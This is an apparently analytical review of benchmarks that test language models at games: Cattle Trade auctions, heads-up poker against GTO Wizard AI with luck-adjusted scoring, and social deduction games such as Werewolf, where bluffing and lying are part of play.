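The prompt contains no strategic advice, but it explains that worthless cards can make an offer look bigger and calls this a bluff. The sample reply for a trade also offers two worthless cards. Cattle Trade can therefore test when a model chooses to bluff, but not whether it would have thought of bluffing by itself.

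The code agents had an advantage because they worked with exact numbers, while the models had to read a text description and keep track of changes. Müller and Müller argue that the models' mistakes come more from poor reasoning than from unclear instructions, since the programs avoid these mistakes without any written prompt. They acknowledge that some of the errors may come from misreading numbers or losing track of the game. But a single line of code can stop a program from bidding more than it owns, so this comparison is little evidence of why a model fails to check.

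### The ranking

The ranking uses 98 of the 242 games, with all ten players and the full auction rules. Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9 percent of its games, compared with the 25 percent each player would win if all four in a game were equally good. It also won most of its games against each of the other nine players.

The program TrackerAgent came second on TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from game results, ahead of every language model except Gemini 3 Flash. SetRaceAgent, another program, also ranked above most of the language models. The remaining language models ranked in the order Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The last two finished ninth and tenth overall, behind all three programs.

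Writing more did not lead to better play. The two best language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote about 1,500 and 80 tokens per decision, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most but was not among the top two.

The next table shows how each player behaved, with the language models in order of their ranking, followed by the three programs. "Points per coin" is the player's score divided by the coins it spent. "Overbids" is the share of auctions in which it bid more than it owned. "Raises own bid" is the share of its auction bids made when nobody else had bid since its last one. "Zero offers" is the share of its trade offers that contained only worthless cards. "Accepts" is the share of other players' trade offers that it accepted. "Keeps card" is how often it used the auctioneer's right to buy.

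| Player | Points per coin | Overbids | Raises own bid | Zero offers | Accepts | Keeps card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.77 | 0.00% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 36.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.46 | 0.35% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.43% | 4.8% | 15.7% | 44.3% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.70 | 0.49% | 75.4% | 17.0% | 45.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.74 | 0.47% | 74.6% | 15.2% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
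| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.87% | 9.1% | 15.6% | 26.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.23 | 1.20% | 78.5% | 25.7% | 51.1% | 15.9% |
| TrackerAgent | 1.55 | 0.00% | 58.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| SetRaceAgent | 1.46 | 0.00% | 67.0% | 23.0% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| EconomyAgent | 0.78 | 0.00% | 59.6% | 30.6% | 14.8% | 14.5% |

Müller and Müller conclude that success is associated more with "strategic coherence" than with how much a player spends or any single skill. They use the term to mean spending efficiently, managing money carefully and adapting bids as the game goes on. Some of the measures behind this conclusion are much stronger evidence than others.

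### Spending measures

Points per coin, which the paper calls capital efficiency, orders the seven language models almost exactly as the ranking does. The rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the measure is partly calculated from the points it is supposed to explain. If two players each spend 2,000 coins and one scores 3,600 while the other scores nothing, their capital efficiencies are 1.8 and 0, whatever caused the difference. A player who spent money well but lost the deciding trade would look inefficient.

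The measure also counts every coin a player pays and ignores those that come back. In the earlier example, a challenger who offers 60 coins against a counter-offer of 50 counts as spending 60, although the trade's net cost was 10.

Another measure, bargaining tightness, covers only trades that a player won after a counter-offer. It divides the smallest total that would have won those trades by the total the player offered. Winning with 60 coins against 50 scores 60/60 = 1, and winning with 500 against 50 scores 60/500 = 0.12. A low score may mean the player wasted money, but offering extra for safety can also be sensible, since the player cannot see the counter-offer. The measure also leaves out lost trades, so a player who always offers 60 and loses to every higher counter-offer would look like an excellent bargainer.

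Overbidding, or bidding more than the player owns, is the most useful of the money measures. It does not depend on the final score, and its rank correlation with results among the language models is also 0.96. The benchmark deliberately allows overbids, though a faster mode caps them at what the player owns. Gemini 3 Flash never overbid, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which finished last, overbid in 1.2 percent of auctions.

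Overbidding is still too rare to explain much of the gap directly. Each game has 40 auctions, and a player can bid in about 30 of them, so a rate of 1.2 percent is roughly one overbid every three games. More likely, overbidding is a sign that a model has lost track of its money, which will probably also lead it to misjudge other bids and trades. Avoiding overbids is not enough to play well, since EconomyAgent never overbid and still finished behind most of the language models.

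### Raising against oneself

A player who already has the highest bid may be wasting money by raising it when no rival is bidding. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds in which it was the only bidder. This could make sense only if the auctioneer would otherwise have kept the card at 840, which would mean valuing it at more than 1,680 coins, almost half of all the money in the game. It looks very much like a mistake, though Müller and Müller point out that one auction is not enough to determine what the model was doing.

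The overall rate at which players raise their own bids doesn't separate good players from bad ones. The two strongest programs did so in 58.7 and 67.0 percent of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 9.1 percent and finished ninth. Among the language models, the rank correlation between fewer such raises and better results is 0.54, and a random ordering of seven models would produce a correlation at least that high more than one time in ten.

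The auction format is part of the problem. Bidding continues until everyone passes in the same round, so the engine keeps prompting the highest bidder for another bid. The auctioneer's right to buy also contributes, because it can make raising one's own bid correct. A better measure would estimate what each card was worth to the auctioneer and count only raises above half that value.

### Bluffing and timing

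The two best language models made the fewest zero offers. In an earlier workshop version of the benchmark, with 33 games and six models, pure bluffing also did badly. This fits the calculation above, in which a modest real offer usually beats a bluff. But TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent offered zero in 27.0 and 23.0 percent of their trades and did well, so frequent bluffing is not always a sign of weak play. The zero-offer rate also combines real bluffs with safe offers to opponents who have no money, and it leaves out bluffs in auctions and offers that pad a single 10-coin card with worthless ones.

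Cattle Trade also produces little evidence about bluffing per game compared with poker. Auctions take up 40 of the 50 to 60 turns, which leaves only 10 to 20 for trades. If Gemini 3 Flash started its share of these, its 8.8 percent comes from only about 10 to 20 zero offers in total. Müller and Müller give no margins of error for the behavioural measures.

Müller and Müller measure how bidding changes over time, which they call phase adaptation, by dividing each bid by the printed value of the animal's complete set and comparing the early and late parts of the game. The average rose from 0.26 to 2.49 for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.22 to 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 0.06 to 1.92 for TrackerAgent and from 0.11 to 1.55 for SetRaceAgent. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed flat, at 2.07 and 2.08. Müller and Müller see the increase as a rational pattern that the best models have picked up and the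 weakest have not.

However, the donkeys multiply the money in the game by about ten between the first card and the last donkey, so a player that always bid the same fraction of its money would bid much more later on, even without a plan for the endgame. Dividing each bid by the money the bidder owns would help separate planning from this effect. The averages also depend heavily on cheap animals, because a bid of 80 coins counts as 8.0 for a chicken and 0.08 for a horse. A high figure does not always mean overpaying, since a chicken set can be worth more than 1,800 points to a player with other sets.

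Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's flat pattern is a real weakness, since the model also paid 1,193 coins for each set it completed, compared with 600 to 750 for the top players, and ran out of money early.

The auctioneer's right to buy gives more consistent results. The workshop version reported that successful models used it more often, and this mostly held in the larger experiment. TrackerAgent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and SetRaceAgent kept the card in 31 to 34 percent of their auctions, while EconomyAgent and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so in about 15 percent. A player who keeps a card pays a rival for it, so this habit is the opposite of hoarding money. The workshop version attributed success to "strategic commitment", measured by how often players kept cards and how much they offered in trades. The larger experiment emphasized efficient spending, but it had more games and a different set of players,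 and the emphasis may change again with the next set.

### How much luck is involved

Scores vary widely from game to game. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points with a standard deviation of 4,026, and its scores ranged from 0 to more than 10,000. Most models played 47 to 50 games, and over that many games the standard error of its average is about 580 points, which is small compared with its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 1,060. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 14 games, so its third place among the language models is much less certain. If its scores varied as much as Gemini 3 Flash's, the standard error of its average would be more than 1,000 points.

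The order of the deck is an obvious source of luck. An early donkey gives everyone money when there are still many cards left to buy, and a player who turns over the fourth card of a set can keep it. Müller and Müller suggest that deck order matters more than seating order, since scores vary by far more than win rates differ between seats. This compares points with percentages, so it cannot show which effect is larger. Scores also vary because of the opponents' play and the randomness of the models' replies. To measure the effect of the deck, a designer could play each shuffled deck four times, moving every player to the next seat each time. Müller and Müller leave a controlled test for future work.

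### Human players and stronger models

No people played, so it is unclear whether the language models' mistakes are unusual. Beginners may also forget how much money they have or accept offers they should have countered. A comparison with people would also help judge the programs. TrackerAgent beat most of the models, which shows that counting cards is enough to beat low-cost models, but it may still be a poor player by human standards.

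The results also can't be generalized to the strongest models. Müller and Müller leave tests of such models with full reasoning budgets to future work, which could show whether the failures are basic or only result from using cheap models. More reasoning would probably help with some failures, such as overbidding, which takes only simple arithmetic to avoid. It might help less with judging how much an opponent wants a card, which is harder.

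Experiments with other games suggest that good programs can still beat language models when resources are scarce. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put language models and several kinds of price-negotiating programs into a market with scarce goods, and the language models lost to the two strongest programs in most comparisons. A program that had learned to negotiate in isolated one-on-one deals also did badly once it had to compete with rivals for partners, which supports testing these skills together.

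*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) shows how much a coded player's results against language models depend on its program. It tested three simple programs in ten strategy board games, each playing against two language models at a time. On the arena's main score, a program that played at random averaged 0.8 percent, one with fixed scores for each type of move averaged 10.0 percent, and one that simulated up to 1,024 continuations before each decision averaged 44.6 percent. Each program played only six matches per game, but the differences are large. The fixed-score program resembles the code agents in Cattle Trade, yet it did much worse against language models than TrackerAgent did. TrackerAgent's second place therefore depends partly on how well its rules suit Cattle Trade, where a player can settle many of the hardest questions by counting cards and money.

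## Poker against a near-optimal opponent

Cattle Trade has no known standard of perfect play, so TrackerAgent's second place could mean that the program plays well or that the language models play badly. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy provides that standard. It can't lose on average if the players swap seats after every hand, so the best an opponent can do is break even. A model's average loss to such a strategy therefore measures how much the model loses through its own mistakes.

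Nobody has worked out an exact equilibrium for full-size no-limit poker, but the best programs play close to one. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models against one of these programs.

### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

Heads-up Texas hold'em is the two-player version of the most popular kind of poker. In the benchmark, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips. One player makes a forced bet of 50 chips, the small blind, and the other makes one of 100, the big blind. They swap these roles after every hand.

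Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three steps: three cards (the flop), one more (the turn) and a last one (the river). The players bet before the flop and again after each step. They can fold, check, call, bet or raise, and "no-limit" means that a player can bet up to their whole stack. The small blind acts first before the flop and last in every later round. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

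Poker players measure results in big blinds won per hundred hands, or bb/100. The big blind here is 100 chips, so a model that loses 16 bb/100 loses an average of 16 chips per hand. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100, but that is against other people, so it isn't comparable with a result against a near-perfect program.

Folding every hand is a better baseline. It loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) if the opponent never folds first.

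### The benchmark's opponent

The opponent is GTO Wizard AI, where GTO stands for "game theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play. It learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it calculates its strategy during the game. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands.

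All four authors work for GTO Wizard, a company whose poker training product is built around this program. The company has a commercial interest in a test that every language model loses, and outsiders can't inspect the program. The win over Slumbot shows that GTO Wizard AI is strong, but not how close it is to equilibrium, because Slumbot considers only a limited set of bet sizes and may have many weaknesses. Provost and colleagues describe their program's exploitability as close to zero but don't give a measurement. The missing measurement matters little for comparing models, since they all faced the same program, but any estimate of how far a model is from perfect play depends partly on the company's unverified claim.

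Each model played 5,000 hands. Both stacks went back to 20,000 chips before every hand, so the model didn't have to manage its chips across hands. It received a text description of the cards, the chips and the betting so far, and replied with an action, an amount if it was betting, and a one- or two-sentence reason. It had no calculator or other tools. The prompt instructed the model to maximize its expected value and described the opponent as an AI that tries to approximate an equilibrium.

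### Removing luck from the results

Poker results are very noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin by poker standards. After 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulated matches, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Over 5,000 hands, the standard error of the average would be about 18 bb/100, which is more than the best model's loss in the GTO Wizard benchmark.

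AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues, removes much of this noise. After each random event with known probabilities, it estimates how much the event changed the value of the agent's position and subtracts that change from the agent's result, so bad luck raises the adjusted result and good luck lowers it.

Suppose both players have put in 100 chips and can't bet any more, one shared card is still to come, and 75 percent of the remaining cards would make the agent the winner. On average the agent wins 50 chips. The table shows the adjustment with exact estimates and with poor ones. The exact estimates are +100 after a good card and −100 after a bad one, which gives +50 before the card. The poor estimates are +60 and −20, which gives +40 before the card.

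| Last card | Chips won | Adjusted, exact estimates | Adjusted, poor estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (75%) | +100 | 100 + (50 − 100) = +50 | 100 + (40 − 60) = +80 |
| Bad (25%) | −100 | −100 + (50 + 100) = +50 | −100 + (40 + 20) = −40 |
| Average | +50 | +50 | +50 |

Exact estimates remove the luck completely, while poor ones leave some noise. Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections average zero for any estimates, so poor estimates don't change the average score, and a player can't raise its score by changing its play to suit the method.

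The method treats the choices of a player with a known strategy as luck, like the cards. Suppose the agent bluffs 100 chips into a pot of 100 against a program that calls half the time. The agent gains 100 chips if the program folds and loses 100 if it calls, so the bluff averages zero. The method counts a call as bad luck and adds 100 chips back.

It also averages over the cards the program could have held. Suppose the program bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the river and the agent calls. The agent wins 200 chips if the program is bluffing and loses 100 if it isn't. If the program's strategy is to make this bet with one bluff for every two strong hands, the call counts as zero no matter which cards the program turns over.

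In Burch and colleagues' hold'em experiment, these adjustments together cut the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10, with a big blind of 2 chips. Because the number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. An older method that corrects only for the dealt cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.29 chips, so most of the gain came from knowing one player's strategy.

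*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among the method's best-known uses. In both cases the researchers knew their program's strategy, as GTO Wizard does. In a match between two language models, nobody knows the exact probabilities of either model's actions, so only the correction for cards is available.

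The adjustment reverses some results in the GTO Wizard benchmark. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won chips at a rate of 29.05 bb/100. Averaging over the cards the program could have held lowers this to 5.52. The method then deducts 9.59 for GPT-5.4's luck with the cards and 13.77 for its luck with the program's choices, which leaves −17.84. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips and behind after the adjustment, so the chip totals alone would suggest that two language models had beaten a superhuman poker program.

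### Playing the same cards twice

Duplicate hands are a simpler way to reduce luck. Two players play a hand, then swap seats and replay it with the same deck, so each gets the cards the other had. If one player wins 40 big blinds with a pair of aces and the other wins only 25 with the same aces, the first player is 15 big blinds ahead over the two hands, and the luck of getting the aces cancels out.

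This needs no estimates and no knowledge of anyone's strategy, so it works between two language models. Softmax uses it in its poker ladder, OS Poker, which plays hands in pairs from the same shuffled deck and rotates the seats by half a table for the second hand. Every player starts each hand with the same number of chips, since the comparison would be unfair if one player had the aces with a full stack and the other had them with only a few chips.

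Duplicate hands do not remove all luck. A player who bluffs at random may bluff in the hand where the opponent folds, and two players with the same cards may face very different bets. A model that keeps notes between hands could also recognize the repeated cards, so a designer should clear its memory or keep the two hands far apart.

### Results

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* reports some margins of error as one standard error and others as 95 percent intervals, so the next table uses its detailed results to give 95 percent margins for every player. All figures are in bb/100.

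| Player | Adjusted for luck | Margin of error | Chips actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | ±7.6 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 | −30.4 |
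| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | ±9.6 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | ±15.0 | −58.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | ±17.8 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | ±29.9 | −190.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | ±26.2 | −269.3 |
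| Moves at random | −284.9 | ±29.6 | −301.7 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 | ±4.3 | −332.4 |

The order of the top five is uncertain. GPT-5.3 at extra-high reasoning is 6.2 bb/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the margin of error on that difference is about 11.7. It probably played better than Gemini 3 Pro, because its lead of 14.0 is larger than the margin of 9.6.

GPT-4o, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did no better than folding every hand, within the margin of error. GPT-4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano did much worse. A model that plays badly can lose far more than the blinds by putting more chips into pots it goes on to lose.

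The improvement over time is far larger than the noise. GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, while GPT-5.3, which Provost and colleagues place two years and nine months later, lost 16. Reasoning also cut GPT-5.4's losses from 57.5 bb/100 to 17.8, but it doesn't guarantee good play, as Grok 4's results show.

The margins of error are wider for weak players. GPT-4's margin is more than four times as wide as GPT-5.3's over the same number of hands. Two likely reasons are that reckless play makes pots bigger and that AIVAT's estimates fit unusual playing styles poorly. Burch and colleagues found that in a small poker game, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8 percent when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, and by 48 to 75 percent when one of them called or raised at random.

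### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses chips even against perfect play, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand. A frequency mistake is playing an equilibrium action too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake. A player who always chooses rock still breaks even against an opponent who mixes all three equally.

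GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only value mistakes. A model could break even here and still lose heavily to an opponent who studied its habits, like the player in Kuhn poker who always folds the Queen. A model skilled at exploiting other players' habits would also get no credit for it, because GTO Wizard AI has few habits to exploit. Provost and colleagues plan to add opponent modelling so the benchmark can also measure frequency mistakes.

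The hands the models play before the flop were compared with those GTO Wizard AI plays, to find frequency mistakes. When the small blind raises, GPT-5.3 raises again with only the best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who notices this can fold nearly everything whenever GPT-5.3 raises again, so GPT-5.3 wins little with its best cards. GTO Wizard AI also raises again with some weaker hands, which hides its strong ones.

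*POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme version of the same example, in which a player bets everything only with a pair of aces. Opponents can then fold anything except aces.

Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably easy to exploit, because the models consider only their own hand and not the full range of hands that either player could hold. However, they didn't measure how much an adaptive opponent would win. Their prompt also gives the models no reason to mix actions. As with the Queen in Kuhn poker, the actions to be mixed are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, so a model that always picks the same one is still following its instructions perfectly. Foster's experiment is better evidence of a general weakness, because the models there had a reason to mix.

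### Misread cards

Some of the errors come from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy. In about 2 percent of hands, GPT-5.3 misjudged whether its cards were of the same suit. Two cards of the same suit are worth slightly more because they make a flush more likely. All the models that Provost and colleagues tested made such errors.

The notation may be partly responsible. Each of the five examples in the paper is a hand whose last card is a spade, such as the queen of diamonds and nine of spades, which the prompt writes as Qd9s. In poker shorthand, the *s* in Q9s means "suited", or two cards of the same suit, and GPT-5.3 called this hand Q9s. The notation wouldn't explain errors in the opposite direction, but a designer could easily test its effect by writing out the names of the suits.

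Other errors are worse. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as five of a kind, which is impossible with a normal deck. Claude Opus 4.5 once misread a single king among the shared cards as a pair.

Provost and colleagues say that misread cards probably explain some but not all of the gap to GTO Wizard AI. Misread suits probably explain very little. GPT-5.3 loses about 0.16 big blinds per hand, so the 2 percent of hands with misread suits would each have to lose 8 big blinds on average to account for the whole loss, which is a lot for an error that usually changes the value of a hand only slightly.

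### Adding expert rules

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tried to reduce such mistakes by giving models written poker advice that fits the current situation. Their system works like this:

1. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, then sorts the hand into one of 23 classes and, after the flop, the betting into one of about 60 patterns.
2. The code gives the hand an attack budget and a defence budget, which limit how much betting it can justify. A pair made with the highest shared card and an ace starts with 3 for attack and 4 for defence in an ordinary pot. Every bet uses up some of the budget, and large bets use more.
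3. The code selects the relevant advice and lists the reasonable actions.
4. The language model chooses one of them, and the code checks that it is legal.

Li and colleagues tested the system against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, over at least 5,000 hands per player. They report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which the table divides by 10 to give bb/100.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
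|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules without a language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The system cut the models' losses by roughly half or more. The paper describes the margins of error as one standard error in its main results but as 95 percent intervals in an appendix. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are still unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 might be.

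The rules account for much of the performance. A version with no language model, which always took the first action on the list, lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with the ordinary prompt and less than either Claude model. Of the three language models, only GPT-5.5 clearly did better with the rules than the rules did alone. Always taking the first action is a crude way to use the list, so a slightly more sophisticated program might close some of the remaining gap without a language model.

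As Li and colleagues stress, their system never consults a poker solver, a program that calculates equilibrium strategies, during play. But the experts who wrote its rules had studied equilibrium strategy, and its advice for play before the flop includes tables of how often to take each action. The result therefore measures a model together with an expert's notes. It shows that much of a model's loss comes from failing to read the situation or apply the right principle, but not that the model could find those principles without help.

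All three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did. Li and colleagues call the comparison indirect. Slumbot's match was in 2022 and its result wasn't adjusted for luck, and losing less to GTO Wizard AI doesn't mean that a model would beat Slumbot.

GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated in June 2026 that no language model had won. No model could win on average against a perfect equilibrium player, so a result close to zero would mean that a model had stopped making mistakes that lose value. The closest result that Li and colleagues report is −5.7, from GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill, and newer models may do better.

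### Solved positions

A cheaper way to measure value mistakes is to ask models about positions for which a solver has already calculated the best action. PokerBench contains 11,000 such positions from six-player games, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it. To cover many situations with few questions, Zhuang and colleagues sorted the shared cards into 11 types and drew an equal number of flops from each.

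This test involves no luck, and a model can finish it without playing a hand. Of the models tested without extra training, GPT-4 scored highest, with 53.55 percent. Zhuang and colleagues also trained smaller models on a separate set of 560,000 positions, then had versions with different scores play against each other, and the higher-scoring versions won.

PokerBench only includes positions where the solver takes one action more than half the time, and it counts that action as the correct answer. If the solver bets 55 percent of the time and checks 45 percent, a model that checks gets the question wrong, even though checking is just as good against equilibrium opponents. Folding a very strong hand counts as the same error, although it loses far more. Because each question has one right answer, the test can't show whether a model mixes its actions.

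The answers also assume that the other players use the solver's strategy, and Zhuang and colleagues point out that equilibrium play doesn't fully exploit opponents' mistakes. A high score therefore suggests that a model has learned standard strategy, but playing the game is still the better test of whether it can apply that strategy over a whole hand.

### Winning against other language models

Most other poker benchmarks have language models play each other. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands, and GPT-5.2 won 143 bb/100 overall. The two newest GPT models in the GTO Wizard benchmark probably play at least as well as GPT-5.2, but no model there comes close to that win rate, because the models face a near-optimal opponent instead of each other.

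The same habit can win chips against one opponent and lose them against another. In a simple example, the pot holds 100 chips on the river, and the model acts last with a medium-strength hand. The opponent has a weaker hand 70 percent of the time and a stronger one 30 percent of the time. The model can check and compare hands, or bet 100 chips.

| Opponent | Model checks | Model bets 100 |
|---|---|---|
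| Folds weak hands and calls with strong ones | +70 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40 |
| Calls with everything | +70 | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = +110 |

Betting loses 30 chips against the careful opponent and gains 40 against the one who calls with every hand. A model that always bets here would look strong in a group of players who call too much, but would lose steadily to GTO Wizard AI. In GTO Wizard's own results table, the program won 241 bb/100 against a player who always checks or calls, even without trying to exploit that player.

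Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) is the largest of these comparisons to describe its method in detail. It had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten. Each game lasted 100 hands, each player started with 100 big blinds, and a player who lost them all was out until the next game. Chips carried over from hand to hand, so, unlike in the GTO Wizard benchmark, an early loss limited what a player could do later.

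To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI began with ten models, ten fixed shuffles and ten seating plans for each shuffle, a method similar to duplicate hands but with ten players. When it later added models, it reused some of the old shuffles so that each new model would get the same cards as the one it replaced. The page also shows that, with the same pair of aces in the same seat, one model won 467 chips and another lost 72.

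GPT-5.2 finished first, and Gemini 3 Flash finished third at about a tenth of the cost. GPT-5.2 played many hands and bet steadily, while Gemini 3 Flash played few hands and bet less. Llama 4 Maverick, which played many hands but rarely bet, did badly. A cautious player can do well at a table with several players partly because weaker players lose their chips to each other, which can't happen with only two players.

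Vals AI ranked players by final chip count and order of elimination. Surviving longer therefore helps a player's rank, so a model may be right to avoid a risky call that would win chips on average. GPT-5.1 finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5, which may reflect either luck or a real difference in play.

TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes another all-model event, in which nine models played for five days. OpenAI's o3 won by playing the most consistently. The article reports that most of the models had trouble with bluffing, the effects of seat order, and basic arithmetic, so a model could beat them without near-perfect play.

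Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, where models compete in chess, Werewolf and poker. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a heads-up no-limit hold'em knockout tournament, held from February 2 to 4, between the eight best models on the poker leaderboard. In a knockout, one unlucky match can eliminate the best player. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Game Arena bases its final rankings on many matches between every pair of models and publishes the software that connects the models to the games.

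This all-play-all design shows who beats whom, including which models can exploit their rivals' mistakes. But the scores depend on who takes part, so adding weak models would help the players who exploit them best. A loss of 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI doesn't change when other models join the leaderboard, though it may change when the company updates its program.

*Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, avoids some of the problems by having each language model write a poker program and entering the programs in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best one. A program can read its cards correctly every time and use a random-number generator to mix its moves, so misread suits and predictable choices need not affect the result. But the test measures whether a model can turn poker strategy into working code, and a model that writes an excellent program might still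 play badly itself.

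## Lying and lie detection in conversation games

Players in a social deduction game bluff in ordinary speech, whereas a poker bluff is a bet and the opponent sees only its size and timing. Members of a secret minority have to invent a story, keep it consistent with what the others find out later, and coordinate it with teammates they can't openly acknowledge. The majority has to work out who is lying from what people say and how they vote.

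### How the games work

*carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* tests the simplest version, with one liar and one vote. One of five players is secretly the Parsnip, and the four Carrots win only if they vote the Parsnip out. They have no firm evidence, and voting out a random player would win 20 percent of the time. In 250 games among copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, the Carrots won 25.2 percent. If their true rate were 20 percent, they would do this well only about 2.6 percent of the time, so the copies probably had some slight ability to detect each other's lies. But because the same model played every seat, the result doesn't show whether the Carrots were good at detecting lies or the Parsnip was bad at lying.

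Werewolf has more roles and lasts several days. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, used a version with eight players: two Werewolves who know each other, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. Each round has three steps:

1. At night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer secretly learns one player's role.
2. In the morning, the survivors debate, with a limit of eight speeches.
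3. Everyone votes, and a player who gets a majority is out.

The Villagers win when both Werewolves are out. The Werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

Bailis and colleagues simulated Werewolf with simple programs to find out how much communication matters. When players shared no information, the Villagers won 1.2 percent of 100,000 games. When the Seer announced every Werewolf it found and everyone believed it, the Villagers won every game. The 1.2 percent rate is probably so low because random votes seldom give anyone a majority. A more useful baseline for judging how well a model identifies Werewolves is a village that removes one random player every day, which would win about 23 percent of its games, ignoring the Doctor.

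A Seer who speaks up becomes the obvious next victim, and a Werewolf can claim to be the Seer too. Werewolves can also give themselves away by mentioning things that an honest player couldn't know. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, by the French start-up Foaster, describes a game in which Kimi-K2 did this. The wolves had attacked a player called Alice, but the Witch, a role with one healing and one deadly potion, had saved her. The morning announcement said only that nobody had died. Kimi-K2, playing a wolf called Hugo, then asked the group why the wolves had chosen Alice.

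Alice pointed out that only the wolves and the Witch knew this. Hugo claimed to be the Witch to explain how he knew. In its private reasoning, Kimi-K2 predicted that the real Witch would stay silent to avoid becoming a target. The lie helped Hugo for a while, until the real Witch used the deadly potion.

### Choosing who plays whom

A designer can put a different model in every seat, put the tested model among copies of a fixed model, or assign one model to each team. The early benchmark LLMARENA put one tested liar among four copies of GPT-3.5. Werewolf Arena and Foaster's benchmark assign one model to each team, so each game has one winning model and one losing model.

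Each model should play both sides equally often, because the sides are rarely equal in strength. Suppose the liars win 60 percent of games between equally good models. A model that plays eight games as the liars and two on the other side would win 5.6 of the ten on average, even if it were no better than its opponent. With five games on each side, it would win 5 on average.

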